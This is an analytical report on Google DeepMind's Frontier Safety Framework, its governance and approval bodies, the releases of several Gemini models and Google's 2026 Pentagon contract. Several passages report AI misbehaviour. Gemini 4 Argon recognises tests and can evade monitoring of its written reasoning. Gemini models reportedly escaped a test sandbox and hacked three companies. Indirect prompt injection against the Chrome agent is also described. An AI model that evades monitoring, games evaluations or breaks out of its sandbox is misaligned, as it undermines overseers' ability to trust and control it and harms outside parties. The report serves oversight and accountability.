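Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets out the current procedure for assessing frontier models. Before a new frontier model is first released outside Google, staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for the abilities a particular threat would require. They try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, since attackers would probably do the same. An updated model needs another full assessment only if it is so much more capable that the earlier reasons for considering it safe may no longer hold.

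In 2024 the laboratory had aimed to test its models more regularly, at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Later versions of the framework do not contain these intervals.

Each critical level has an alert threshold set a little below it. A model that crosses the alert threshold for cyber uplift may not have reached the critical level yet, but it might before the next full assessment. The gap is supposed to give the laboratory time to prepare.

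When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company prepares a response plan. Staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, involving internal and external experts "as needed". Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the original test was too easy, but it also lets the company change its own threshold after a model has crossed it.

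If the model has in fact reached cyber uplift level 1, the laboratory develops safeguards for it, which may include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, verifying users and paying outsiders who find flaws. Staff test these safeguards by attacking them, and estimate the remaining risk. They also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

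Google also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. For cyber uplift, Google DeepMind recommends a security level designed to withstand insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It thinks stricter security would probably slow innovation too much, because defenders can also use AI.

The last step before release is approval. External deployment can take place "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The reviewers may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. They may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case one more release adds less risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but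 if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the others.

A model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as acceptable under the Framework and needs no safety case, though Google's ordinary reviews still apply. The earlier judgment about whether a model has reached a threshold is therefore important, but the Framework identifies who makes it only as "we".

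Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade oversight, but none for cyberattacks. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a risk assessment and an approval, but no safety case.

### From named councils to a "governance function"

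The first version of the Framework did not name a reviewer, and said that "we" would formulate the response plan (Google DeepMind, 2024). In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the Framework exploratory and hoped to have it fully in place by early 2025.

Version 2.0 was more specific. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. Google DeepMind listed the ASC, the RSC "and/or Google Trust & Compliance Council" as examples. The Trust & Compliance Council belongs to Google, not the laboratory, and the Framework gives no details of its members or powers. The ASC would also periodically review how the laboratory was implementing the Framework.

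On paper, this gave the ASC approval power for the first time, although the words "such as" and "and/or" weaken it considerably. Under that wording, the RSC or an unnamed fourth body could have approved a plan alone. Two months later, Dragan and colleagues still said only that the ASC made recommendations. It may have approved response plans and advised on everything else, or another body may have given the approvals in practice.

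Even in version 2.0, the named councils approved only the response plan. An unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body" would decide on the safety case, and therefore on the release. In its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that a model would become generally available "only if it is approved", without saying by whom.

The people who would apply these rules had helped write them. Nine people led the work on version 2.0, including RSC co-chair Helen King, Demis Hassabis, and Tom Lue. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identified Lue as the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance. Legg, Kent Walker, and the RSC's other co-chair, Lila Ibrahim, also contributed.

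Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released in September 2025, no longer names any of the three councils. It assigns the decision on whether a safety case is adequate to an "appropriate governance function" and drops the requirement that someone approve the response plan. It also replaces the ASC's periodic review with a promise that the laboratory will assess, at least once a year, whether the Framework is still suitable and whether the laboratory has followed it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review the result.

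In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a three-sentence section on governance. It mentions a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures", but no council, committee or job title.

| Version | Named reviewers | What waits for approval | Pausing work if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | None | No approval by a body, though some releases wait for safeguards to pass tests | "Would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols |
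| 2.0, February 2025 | ASC, RSC and/or Google Trust & Compliance Council, as examples | Response plans, and general release of a model at a critical level | The plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | None | External release of a model at a critical level, and some internal use | No explicit hold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | The same, plus models at the new tracked levels | No explicit hold |

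None of the framework's four versions uses "must" for a reviewer's duty. Version 2.0 uses "will" for the approval of response plans, and later versions are about as firm, saying that deployments "take place only after" a favorable decision. The wording on pauses became weaker because Google DeepMind no longer says outright that it would pause. Version 3.1 still implies a pause, since it treats a model that has reached a critical level without adequate security as unacceptable even for further development.

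Not every change gave the company more freedom. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both later versions omit this warning, although the company still argues that safeguards work best if the whole industry uses them.

The laboratory does not appear to have explained why it removed the councils' names. It may have wanted to avoid revising a public document after every reorganization, or another body may have taken over the councils' role. The best candidate for such a body is the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) said that February approves model releases. But Google has not said that the forum is the "appropriate governance function", and a "function" could also be a department or a single executive. The ASC may still advise whoever makes the decisions.

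### Release to the public and use inside Google

Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions. A limited release to selected customers did not need that approval. Since version 3.0, the rule has covered external deployments in general.

Version 3.1 has an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google may skip the capability assessment for these if the governance function finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This makes sense because outside testers may discover what the model can do, but the governance function then has to judge the risk without that assessment.

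The rules for use inside Google are narrower. Version 3.0 expanded the oversight of internal deployments, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported, but the new requirement applied only to models that had reached a critical level in machine learning research. The concern is that a model could speed up AI development so much that people lose the ability to manage it, and that this could happen before anyone outside the company had used the model.

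Version 3.0 required approval for "large scale" internal deployments of such models. Version 3.1 instead requires it for "high-risk" deployments, for example when employees use a model to automate AI research or to build Google's security infrastructure. The new wording probably fits the danger better, because a small team could do serious damage with a model that has access to critical systems, while thousands of employees could safely use the same model to summarize meetings. But "large scale" is easier to check than "high-risk", which depends on a judgment of what could go wrong.

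The internal rule now also applies to the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

A model reaches the lower of the two research thresholds when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster as a result. On a plain reading, the threshold would apply only after Google had used the model this way, and only then would the next high-risk use need a safety case. The earlier definition also covered models that "can" be used this way, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The alert threshold is meant to provide earlier notice, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

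The Framework does not require approval for internal use of models that reach the cyber uplift or other misuse thresholds. Google DeepMind reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model. Those measures don't help against a model that acts on its own, but the stealth threshold may cover that case.

Further training is the least regulated stage. Google can keep developing a model that has reached a critical level as long as its weights are secure enough, and does not have to add safeguards against misuse until release.

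### The dispute over Google's discretion

Criticism began within days of the first version. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, objected that DeepMind had published plans and aims but no commitments. The framework listed possible safeguards without specifying which test results would require each one. It also left unclear whether "deployment" included internal use, which Stein-Perlman thought might account for much of the risk.

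A senior Google DeepMind employee, presumably Rohin Shah, who later helped write version 2.0, replied in the comments. He wrote that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, although research models would require the laboratory to think about internal use as well. The laboratory preferred to try the Framework and fix any problems before committing to it, since the science was at an early stage. He was glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make. The laboratory was already testing for dangerous capabilities without having formally promised to, and had published results for Gemini 1.5.

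This was a fair answer in May 2024, because a company that promises too much too early will either break its promises or stick to bad ones. Later versions also dealt with some of the complaints by requiring safety cases, covering some internal use and including the risk of misaligned AI, which the first version had put off.

A researcher at GovAI, a research organization that had given input on version 2.0, reviewed version 3.1 in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The researcher thought the new version was an improvement overall and particularly liked the tracked levels and the stronger security, but said the governance section did not make clear who was responsible for which decisions, "who can block a deployment", or what would happen if internal teams disagreed. The researcher also wanted to know when outside experts would take part and what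 they would see, and pointed out that Anthropic had promised external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, is much harsher. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines five companies' documents, including version 2.0, and concludes that the gaps in them reflect real inadequacies in the companies' plans. That conclusion may be wrong, since a company may have better plans than it publishes. Stein-Perlman had heard that DeepMind's safety team had such plans, though outsiders cannot hold Google to plans they have not seen.

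Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to either of these later criticisms. Its general defense is in the Framework, which states that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, that the company's assessments will often be partly subjective, and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Dragan, King and Dafoe similarly warned in 2024 that strict safeguards could slow innovation and keep useful capabilities from people.

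Nobody yet knows how to measure exactly how much a model helps an attacker, which is a good reason for imprecise thresholds but a poor one for not naming the approver. Google DeepMind could name the approver without any advance in the science, and in February 2025 it had partly done so.

Legg does not seem to think companies should have all of this discretion. In April 2025 he told Axios that AGI would be a very powerful technology and that it "can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025).

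## How Gemini models are approved for release

The Launch Review forum may be the unnamed "governance function" that decides on risky models under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google has published very little about the forum, so the best evidence of how approval works comes from the tests that precede approval and from the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon.

### The tests before the decision

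The developers of a Gemini model test it during training. They check its answers against Google's content policies, which cover subjects such as child safety, dangerous material and medical information. If the model does badly, they can train it further on better answers or add filters that catch harmful output. Google described these steps in its February 2026 progress report as part of a process that runs from early research to monitoring after launch.

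Staff outside the development team run separate tests, called assurance evaluations, and the results inform the review and the release. Developers who have spent months improving a model against certain tests will usually produce one that passes them, whether or not it is safer in general. Staff on other teams have less at stake in the result, though they still work for a company with an interest in releasing the model.

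Google also uses red teams, which attack a model the way a malicious user might. Its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. That number is hard to interpret because Google did not report how many exercises found a serious problem or whether any delayed a launch. A newer group, the Novel AI Testing team, focuses on agents and on products that use personal data.

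Google gives the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its models and works with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It claims that this scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in the Frontier Safety Framework. That seems overstated, because testing whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, shows what the model can do but not whether Google followed its own procedures. An auditor would have to check that. Google also does not describe any right for these outside testers to delay a release.

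Before a launch, reviewers assess the model's risks and decide whether it needs more safeguards. Google's description of this step does not list blocking a release as a possible outcome. This omission may matter less than it seems, because requiring more safeguards can delay a model for a long time.

### The forum that approves models

Google's February 2026 report describes the Launch Review forum in half a sentence, which states that it "approves model releases". A Gemini model therefore formally needs the forum's approval before release.

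Google did not say who sits on the forum, who chairs it, whether it votes or what happens when its members disagree. The forum belongs to Google DeepMind, so its members presumably work for Koray Kavukcuoglu, who, according to Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, also oversees the development of the Gemini models. Unless some members come from other parts of Google, they would have to go against their own boss to refuse a model. He could perhaps overrule them, and Pichai almost certainly could.

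The forum must also be busy. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page, which lists public summaries of its models, has 16 cards in its Gemini section dated between February 19 and November 5, 2026. That is about one every two weeks, not counting the models for video, music and robots. Many of these are small variants of existing models and probably need little discussion. But a group that approves a model every two weeks will tend to develop a routine, and it must still notice the rare model that needs a different decision.

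Google's February 2026 report does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). This is odd, because Helen King, one of the council's co-chairs, co-wrote *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), the Google blog post that introduced the report.

Google does not appear to have explained how the forum and the council are related, or to have said when the forum began. The forum may have taken over release decisions from the council, or it may make them with the council's advice. The two could also share many members. Their published remits fit together reasonably well, since the council looks at research and collaborations that may never lead to a launch.

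### A separate route for applications

A product built on an approved model goes through other reviews. Google wrote that it checks application launches through its "launch infrastructure", centralized reviews by risk experts, and several forums for particular kinds of application. It describes these launches as "reviewed" and uses "approves" only for the model forum, although some of the application forums may well have the power to approve launches too.

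Gemini in the Chrome browser shows why one review is not enough. Google has begun to let the model carry out multi-step tasks on the web, where a malicious page can contain hidden instructions designed to take control of it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Google therefore limited the agent to data related to its task and made it ask the user before buying something, posting on social media or using a password. It also added a second AI model, the User Alignment Critic, which vetoes actions that do not match what the user wants. This is the only veto that Google describes in the report.

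None of these protections is part of Gemini itself, so the forum could have approved the model without considering them. The same is true of Personal Intelligence, which connects the Gemini app or Search to a user's data. Testing the underlying model would not have shown whether Google was right to let users decide which sources to connect.

The two routes depend on each other. If the model forum approves a model because it expects products to filter its answers, the people who review those products need to know this, but Google does not describe how they would find out. Google also sells access to Gemini to outside developers, whose applications presumably go through neither route and are subject only to Google's usage policies.

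Simultaneous launches make the coordination harder. Google launched Gemini 3 together with several new products, including a coding tool and an agent that sorts email. In *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025), Kavukcuoglu said his teams were so synchronized that they were "ready to release something together" when the model was finished. This is efficient, but a late objection to the model would also delay the products.

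### Gemini 2.5 Pro: released before its model card

On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google did not publish a model card with it. On April 3, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that this was because Google considered the release "experimental".

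Google had also called Bard "experimental" two years earlier. The label may be a fair warning to users that a product is unfinished, but it is a weaker reason for not reporting safety tests, since people can misuse an experimental model just as easily as a finished one. The lack of reporting can also last. Google DeepMind lists no model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that it released that model "as an experimental model only".

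Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune on April 9 that the release without a safety report apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google told them that it had run development and assurance evaluations before the release. If so, Google had tested the model in time and only its public report was late. But nobody outside Google could check that claim, and according to PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

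The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after the release and did not end the criticism. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google revised it for a new version of the model dated May 6, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, and the card now online is from June 27.

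Google eventually published some results. According to a summary in the MIT AI Agent Index, 2.5 Pro generally broke Google's content policies less often than its predecessor, though Google gave no absolute numbers. The model could provide detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but Google DeepMind found that no current Gemini model consistently or completely got a user through the "key bottleneck stages", the steps where an attempt to build a weapon is most likely to fail. It concluded that 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical capability level for such weapons. This was partly a qualitative judgment, so it matters who made it and whether anyone disagreed.

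In August 2025, a group of British parliamentarians sent Google DeepMind a letter, reported by Fortune (2025), calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and a failure to honor the company's promises at the summit. They also objected that the card gave no substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK institute had taken part in the testing.

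A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit. The spokesperson also said that the company's models undergo checks by the UK institute and other third parties, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This reply answered the question about the institute five months after the release. The spokesperson did not say whether the institute had tested the model before the public had access, when the results could have informed the release decision.

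The dispute is about disclosure, and it does not show that Google skipped or ignored a review. The internal reviewers may have seen everything they needed in March. But if a company tells the public about its tests only after the launch, critics cannot influence the decision to release and have little way of knowing whether the internal reviewers influenced it.

### Gemini 3 Pro: past the alert threshold

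Google handled its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, differently. It released the model on November 18, 2025, and the model card has the same date. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card included more essential information than earlier ones, for example about the training data and intended uses. It also published a separate report on how the model performed against the Frontier Safety Framework's thresholds.

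The tests covered cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation had just become a category in the Framework, and Google tested whether the model could systematically change what users believe or do in conversation, in a way that someone could exploit to cause severe harm. For cyberattacks, staff assessed how much the model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack if an attacker built it into a larger system, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. This is a sensible question because a serious attacker is unlikely to use a chatbot on its own.

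Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind repeated this when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and wrote that the newer model was better at cyber tasks but also fell between the two levels. The passage is reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that comments on AI companies' documents.

On the cyber tests, Google DeepMind therefore only had to show that Gemini 3 Pro was not yet critically dangerous. It could release the model without arguing that safeguards made such a danger acceptable. Google said it published the Framework report to explain "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". It also reported that the model was more resistant to prompt injection, less likely to flatter users and better protected against use in cyberattacks.

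For this release, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and named it at the outset instead of months later. Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others also independently assessed the model. This is a clear improvement on the 2.5 Pro release, although Google commissioned or arranged all of this testing and alone decided whether to release the model.

Kavukcuoglu told Albergotti that Google invested a lot in testing, but that nothing could replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something in many different ways". He was talking mainly about quality and unexpected abilities, but the same reasoning applies to safety, so reviewers approve a model before anyone has the best evidence about it.

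Google reported less detail for the update. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's known limitations and evaluation approach. This avoids repetition when two models are nearly the same, but it is less satisfactory when the newer model is measurably better at something the company regards as dangerous.

### Gemini 4 Argon: a release in stages

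Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, but made it available only to selected organizations that defend computer systems, through its Fairwind Program for trusted security partners. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as suited to coding, office work and cyber defense.

Google restricted the release mainly because the model can find, confirm and repair software flaws without help, and a similar ability would help an attacker. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, Google said that a model this capable needed a phased release and that it would use the first users' feedback to improve the safeguards. Google was also taking part in a voluntary process that gives the US government access to models before their release. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini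 4 Argon*, the company promised wider access "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

Less than two weeks later, on October 13, Google opened Argon to developers and businesses around the world and to paying subscribers of the Gemini app, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. It also planned to admit hundreds more partners to the Fairwind Program.

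The partners get a version without the cyber safeguards, because those would also block legitimate defensive work. For them, Google relies on choosing the right users instead of limiting what the model will do. That is reasonable for a few well-known security firms, but vetting everyone properly becomes harder as the number of partners reaches the hundreds.

The safety documents for Argon are far longer than those for earlier models. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long and the model card is 14. On the day of the wide release, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post on Google's blog. The safety report is dated October, so the first Fairwind partners had the model before Google DeepMind published the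 report.

In the report's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Google DeepMind describes "a significant step up in capability" over previous Gemini models. It could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds:

- the critical level for helping with cyberattacks;
- the critical level for giving someone information useful for a biological weapon;
- the lower, tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

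The word "approaching" leaves it unclear whether a safety case is required, because only a model that has reached a critical level needs one. If Google cannot rule out that a model is approaching a threshold, it may also be unable to rule out that the model has crossed it. It is safer to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, and the new safeguards suggest that Google at least partly did so.

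Google also assessed whether people could lose control of the model. It found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Parts of that process were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The finding also matters for internal use, since thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when it was announced.

Mowshowitz thought the model was not dangerous enough to raise major alarms, and welcomed the length of the report. But he found many of its scores impossible to interpret. He also complained that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Google's statement in the model card that the red team's results "satisfied required launch thresholds" did little to reassure him.

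The phrase suggests that Argon had to pass some kind of test before it could launch. A threshold set in advance is harder to dismiss than a general impression, provided that nobody lowers it to speed up a launch. Jen Gennai had suggested lowering the standard for fairness in this way before Bard's release.

A more basic problem is that Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier models did. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users. Mowshowitz quotes reasoning in which Argon rejects a hack because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". He thought the evidence was mixed on how much this awareness changed the results. Google regards reading the model's written reasoning as one of its most effective checks. But Argon can often evade this monitoring when it has an incentive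 to, although it then performs worse on difficult tasks.

Google's judgments about Argon were increasingly "holistic", meaning that staff ran many tests and then decided what the results showed overall. Mowshowitz thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He found the major laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, but noted that none of them would commit to anything. Holistic judgment makes the membership of the Launch Review forum more important, because a different group could reach a different decision from the same 217 pages.

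The three launches compare as follows:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release outside Google | March 25, 2025, to anyone, as "experimental" | November 18, 2025 | September 30, 2026, to selected cyber defenders |
| Model card | Weeks later | Same day | Dated October 13, the day of the wide release |
| Main published result | Below the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Past the alert threshold for cyberattacks, below the critical level | Possibly approaching two critical levels and one tracked level |
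| Outside testing | UK AI Security Institute and others, confirmed in August | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others | External red teams, and access for the US government |

Google's disclosure improved a good deal over these 18 months, but the company still said little about who decided whether to release a model. Those decisions also became harder because the models moved closer to the thresholds.

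### Why Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google abandoned a flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Pichai had said that it would come out in June 2026. In September, after months of delay, the company announced that it no longer planned to release the model, according to CNA. Google does not appear to have given a reason.

Nothing on the public record indicates that reviewers had found Gemini 3.5 Pro unsafe. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* took the view that Google had chosen to concentrate on Gemini 4. The timing fits that explanation, since Demis Hassabis was already praising Gemini 4's progress in August, and a Gemini 3.5 Pro released in September would have been Google's best model for only a few weeks.

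Argon's release is also some evidence against the safety explanation. Argon was a significant step up from earlier Gemini models in the areas that worried Google most, but Google released it in stages with new safeguards. Google could probably have done the same with a weaker model. It had already released the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so whatever was wrong with 3.5 Pro did not affect the whole Gemini 3.5 family.

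However, the arrival of Gemini 4 explains the cancellation in September better than it explains the missed date in June. The delay could have been caused by disappointing test scores, a shortage of computing power, the departure of several Gemini project leaders, or a safety problem specific to this model. A commercial or technical cause is still the most likely, but that is an inference from the timing.

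### The models that hacked three companies during a test

In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget. No launch review could have prevented this, because the harm came from a test, and the forum decides whether to release a model based on tests that staff have already run.

Google already knew about the general danger. In its February report, it described a "sandbox", a closed copy of the kinds of online services an agent would use, where staff could test agents without exposing the public web to harm. It was also introducing "buddy agents", programs that check in real time that the agent under test follows the rules. These protections either failed or did not cover the tests that went wrong.

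By the time of the Argon announcement, Google's listed safeguards included isolated sandboxes for risky training and tests, and monitoring that can stop a model mid-task. Mowshowitz's account of the safety report adds that the monitors can call in a dedicated response team. Google may have strengthened these measures because of the incident, or it may have planned them earlier.

None of the published responsibilities clearly covers the break-ins, so it is unclear which internal body dealt with them. The response team is the most likely candidate if it existed at the time, but such a team normally contains a problem and lets someone else decide whether testing should continue.

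### No recorded refusal

There appears to be no public record of a Google review body delaying or stopping a Gemini release. The closest case is Argon's two weeks of restricted access. The Launch Review forum may have required the restriction as a condition of approval, but Google presented the staged release as the company's own plan and also had the US government's process to consider.

Reviewers may well have privately sent Gemini models back for more work. Outsiders would not notice a delay of a few weeks before an unannounced launch, and Google would have little reason to mention it. Google explained in 2022 why it was withholding its image model Imagen, but it does not seem to have published a similar explanation for any version of Gemini.

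## The 2025 change to the AI Principles and the 2026 Pentagon contract

In February 2025 Google rewrote the AI Principles, which its reviewers had applied since 2018, and dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". There seems to be no public evidence that any of the company's review bodies had a say in either decision.

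### The old text and the new one

These are the main passages, abridged, from the 2018 post by Google and from Google's *AI Principles*, the document that replaced it:

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention, though Google promises to promote privacy and security |
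| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technology whose purpose contravenes them | "Appropriate" human oversight and due diligence, to align with them |
| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Nearly the same wording |

The 2025 AI Principles kept the weighing of benefits against risks but dropped the 2018 list of things Google would not build. The list's entries on weapons, surveillance and human rights had no exception for projects with large benefits, so a reviewer who had concluded that a product was a weapon did not need to estimate its benefits. Under the 2025 text, the same reviewer has to argue that the risks are too high for the benefits, and the people who want the contract can count national security among those benefits.

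The old list led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, campaigned internally against the Pentagon contract and resigned after Google signed it. His essay is the most detailed account of the dispute, but he took part in it, and he warns readers that they cannot verify what he writes about private conversations.

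The 2025 change also removed the clause on which reviewers had based some of their own work, including the surveillance framework they began piloting in 2022. Google does not appear to have said whether past decisions based on the deleted clauses still count as precedents.

### Google's reasons

Demis Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change on February 4, 2025, in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post that also covered the company's annual report and the new version of the Frontier Safety Framework. They gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and said that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work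 together on AI that "supports national security".

The first two reasons explain why a company might update an old document, but wider use of chatbots does not make a rule against building weapons outdated. The third could explain the deletion, although Hassabis and Manyika did not make that connection. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) noted that they did not mention the removal of the earlier promises, and that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

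That month, US senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to Pichai that the revision raised "more questions than answers" about which technologies Google would and would not develop (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). A year later, Google wrote only that the update reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

Hassabis gave a fuller defense in an interview that Turner quotes. The interviewer asked whether he had compromised, given that DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google had come with a promise to keep its technology out of military use. Hassabis answered that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, so the company needed to work with governments. He said this would also help it work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He added, "Nothing's changed about our principles," and said the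 fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

He is right that this test dates from 2018, and the text still includes respect for international law and human rights in some form. But the claim leaves out the list of prohibitions, the part employees had fought for after Project Maven. Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. By that standard the remaining test is hardly a principle, because a project fails it only if the people applying it decide that it does.

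### From the Pentagon's demand to the signature

According to Turner, the Pentagon sent a memo on January 9, 2026, giving all its AI contractors 180 days, until July 8, to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Google had apparently already agreed to such terms for unclassified work, according to press reports that Turner relayed to colleagues in February.

Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind, had a contract with the Pentagon that ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon gave it until a Friday afternoon to remove those limits, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then announced that the Pentagon would stop working with Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors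 to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline.

Google's managers therefore knew what might happen if they refused, but their employees were pressing them to refuse. Within a day or two, Turner had collected about 250 signatures from Google DeepMind and Google Research on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times, in an article Turner quotes, reported that the brief and the memory of Project Maven made some Pentagon officials doubt that Google would stick to a contract.

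Turner writes that all through March, senior managers told him not to worry because Google's leaders would not accept "all lawful use". He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, but as far as he could tell, it persuaded none of them.

In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI work. The press reported the contract within days. Turner found out at 11:45 one night from a Signal group chat, and he writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Google never announced the deal internally. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, a newsletter issue from that week, also reports that the signing blindsided and enraged some employees. The letter's signers knew a deal was possible, so the surprise must have been about its timing and terms.

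OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to contracts similar to Google's, and Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to refuse, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

### What the contract reportedly allows

The contract does not appear to be public, so its terms come from press reports. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, citing the news site The Information, describes a ban on using Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The article adds that Google has no right to control or veto the government's decisions about how to use the AI.

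"Ban" may be too strong a word. In the passage Turner quotes, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes. Turner reads "should not" as non-binding, and lawyers who want to prohibit something usually write "shall not", but it is hard to be sure without the rest of the contract. Even a binding version would prohibit only domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" oversight, and the government would presumably judge what is appropriate.

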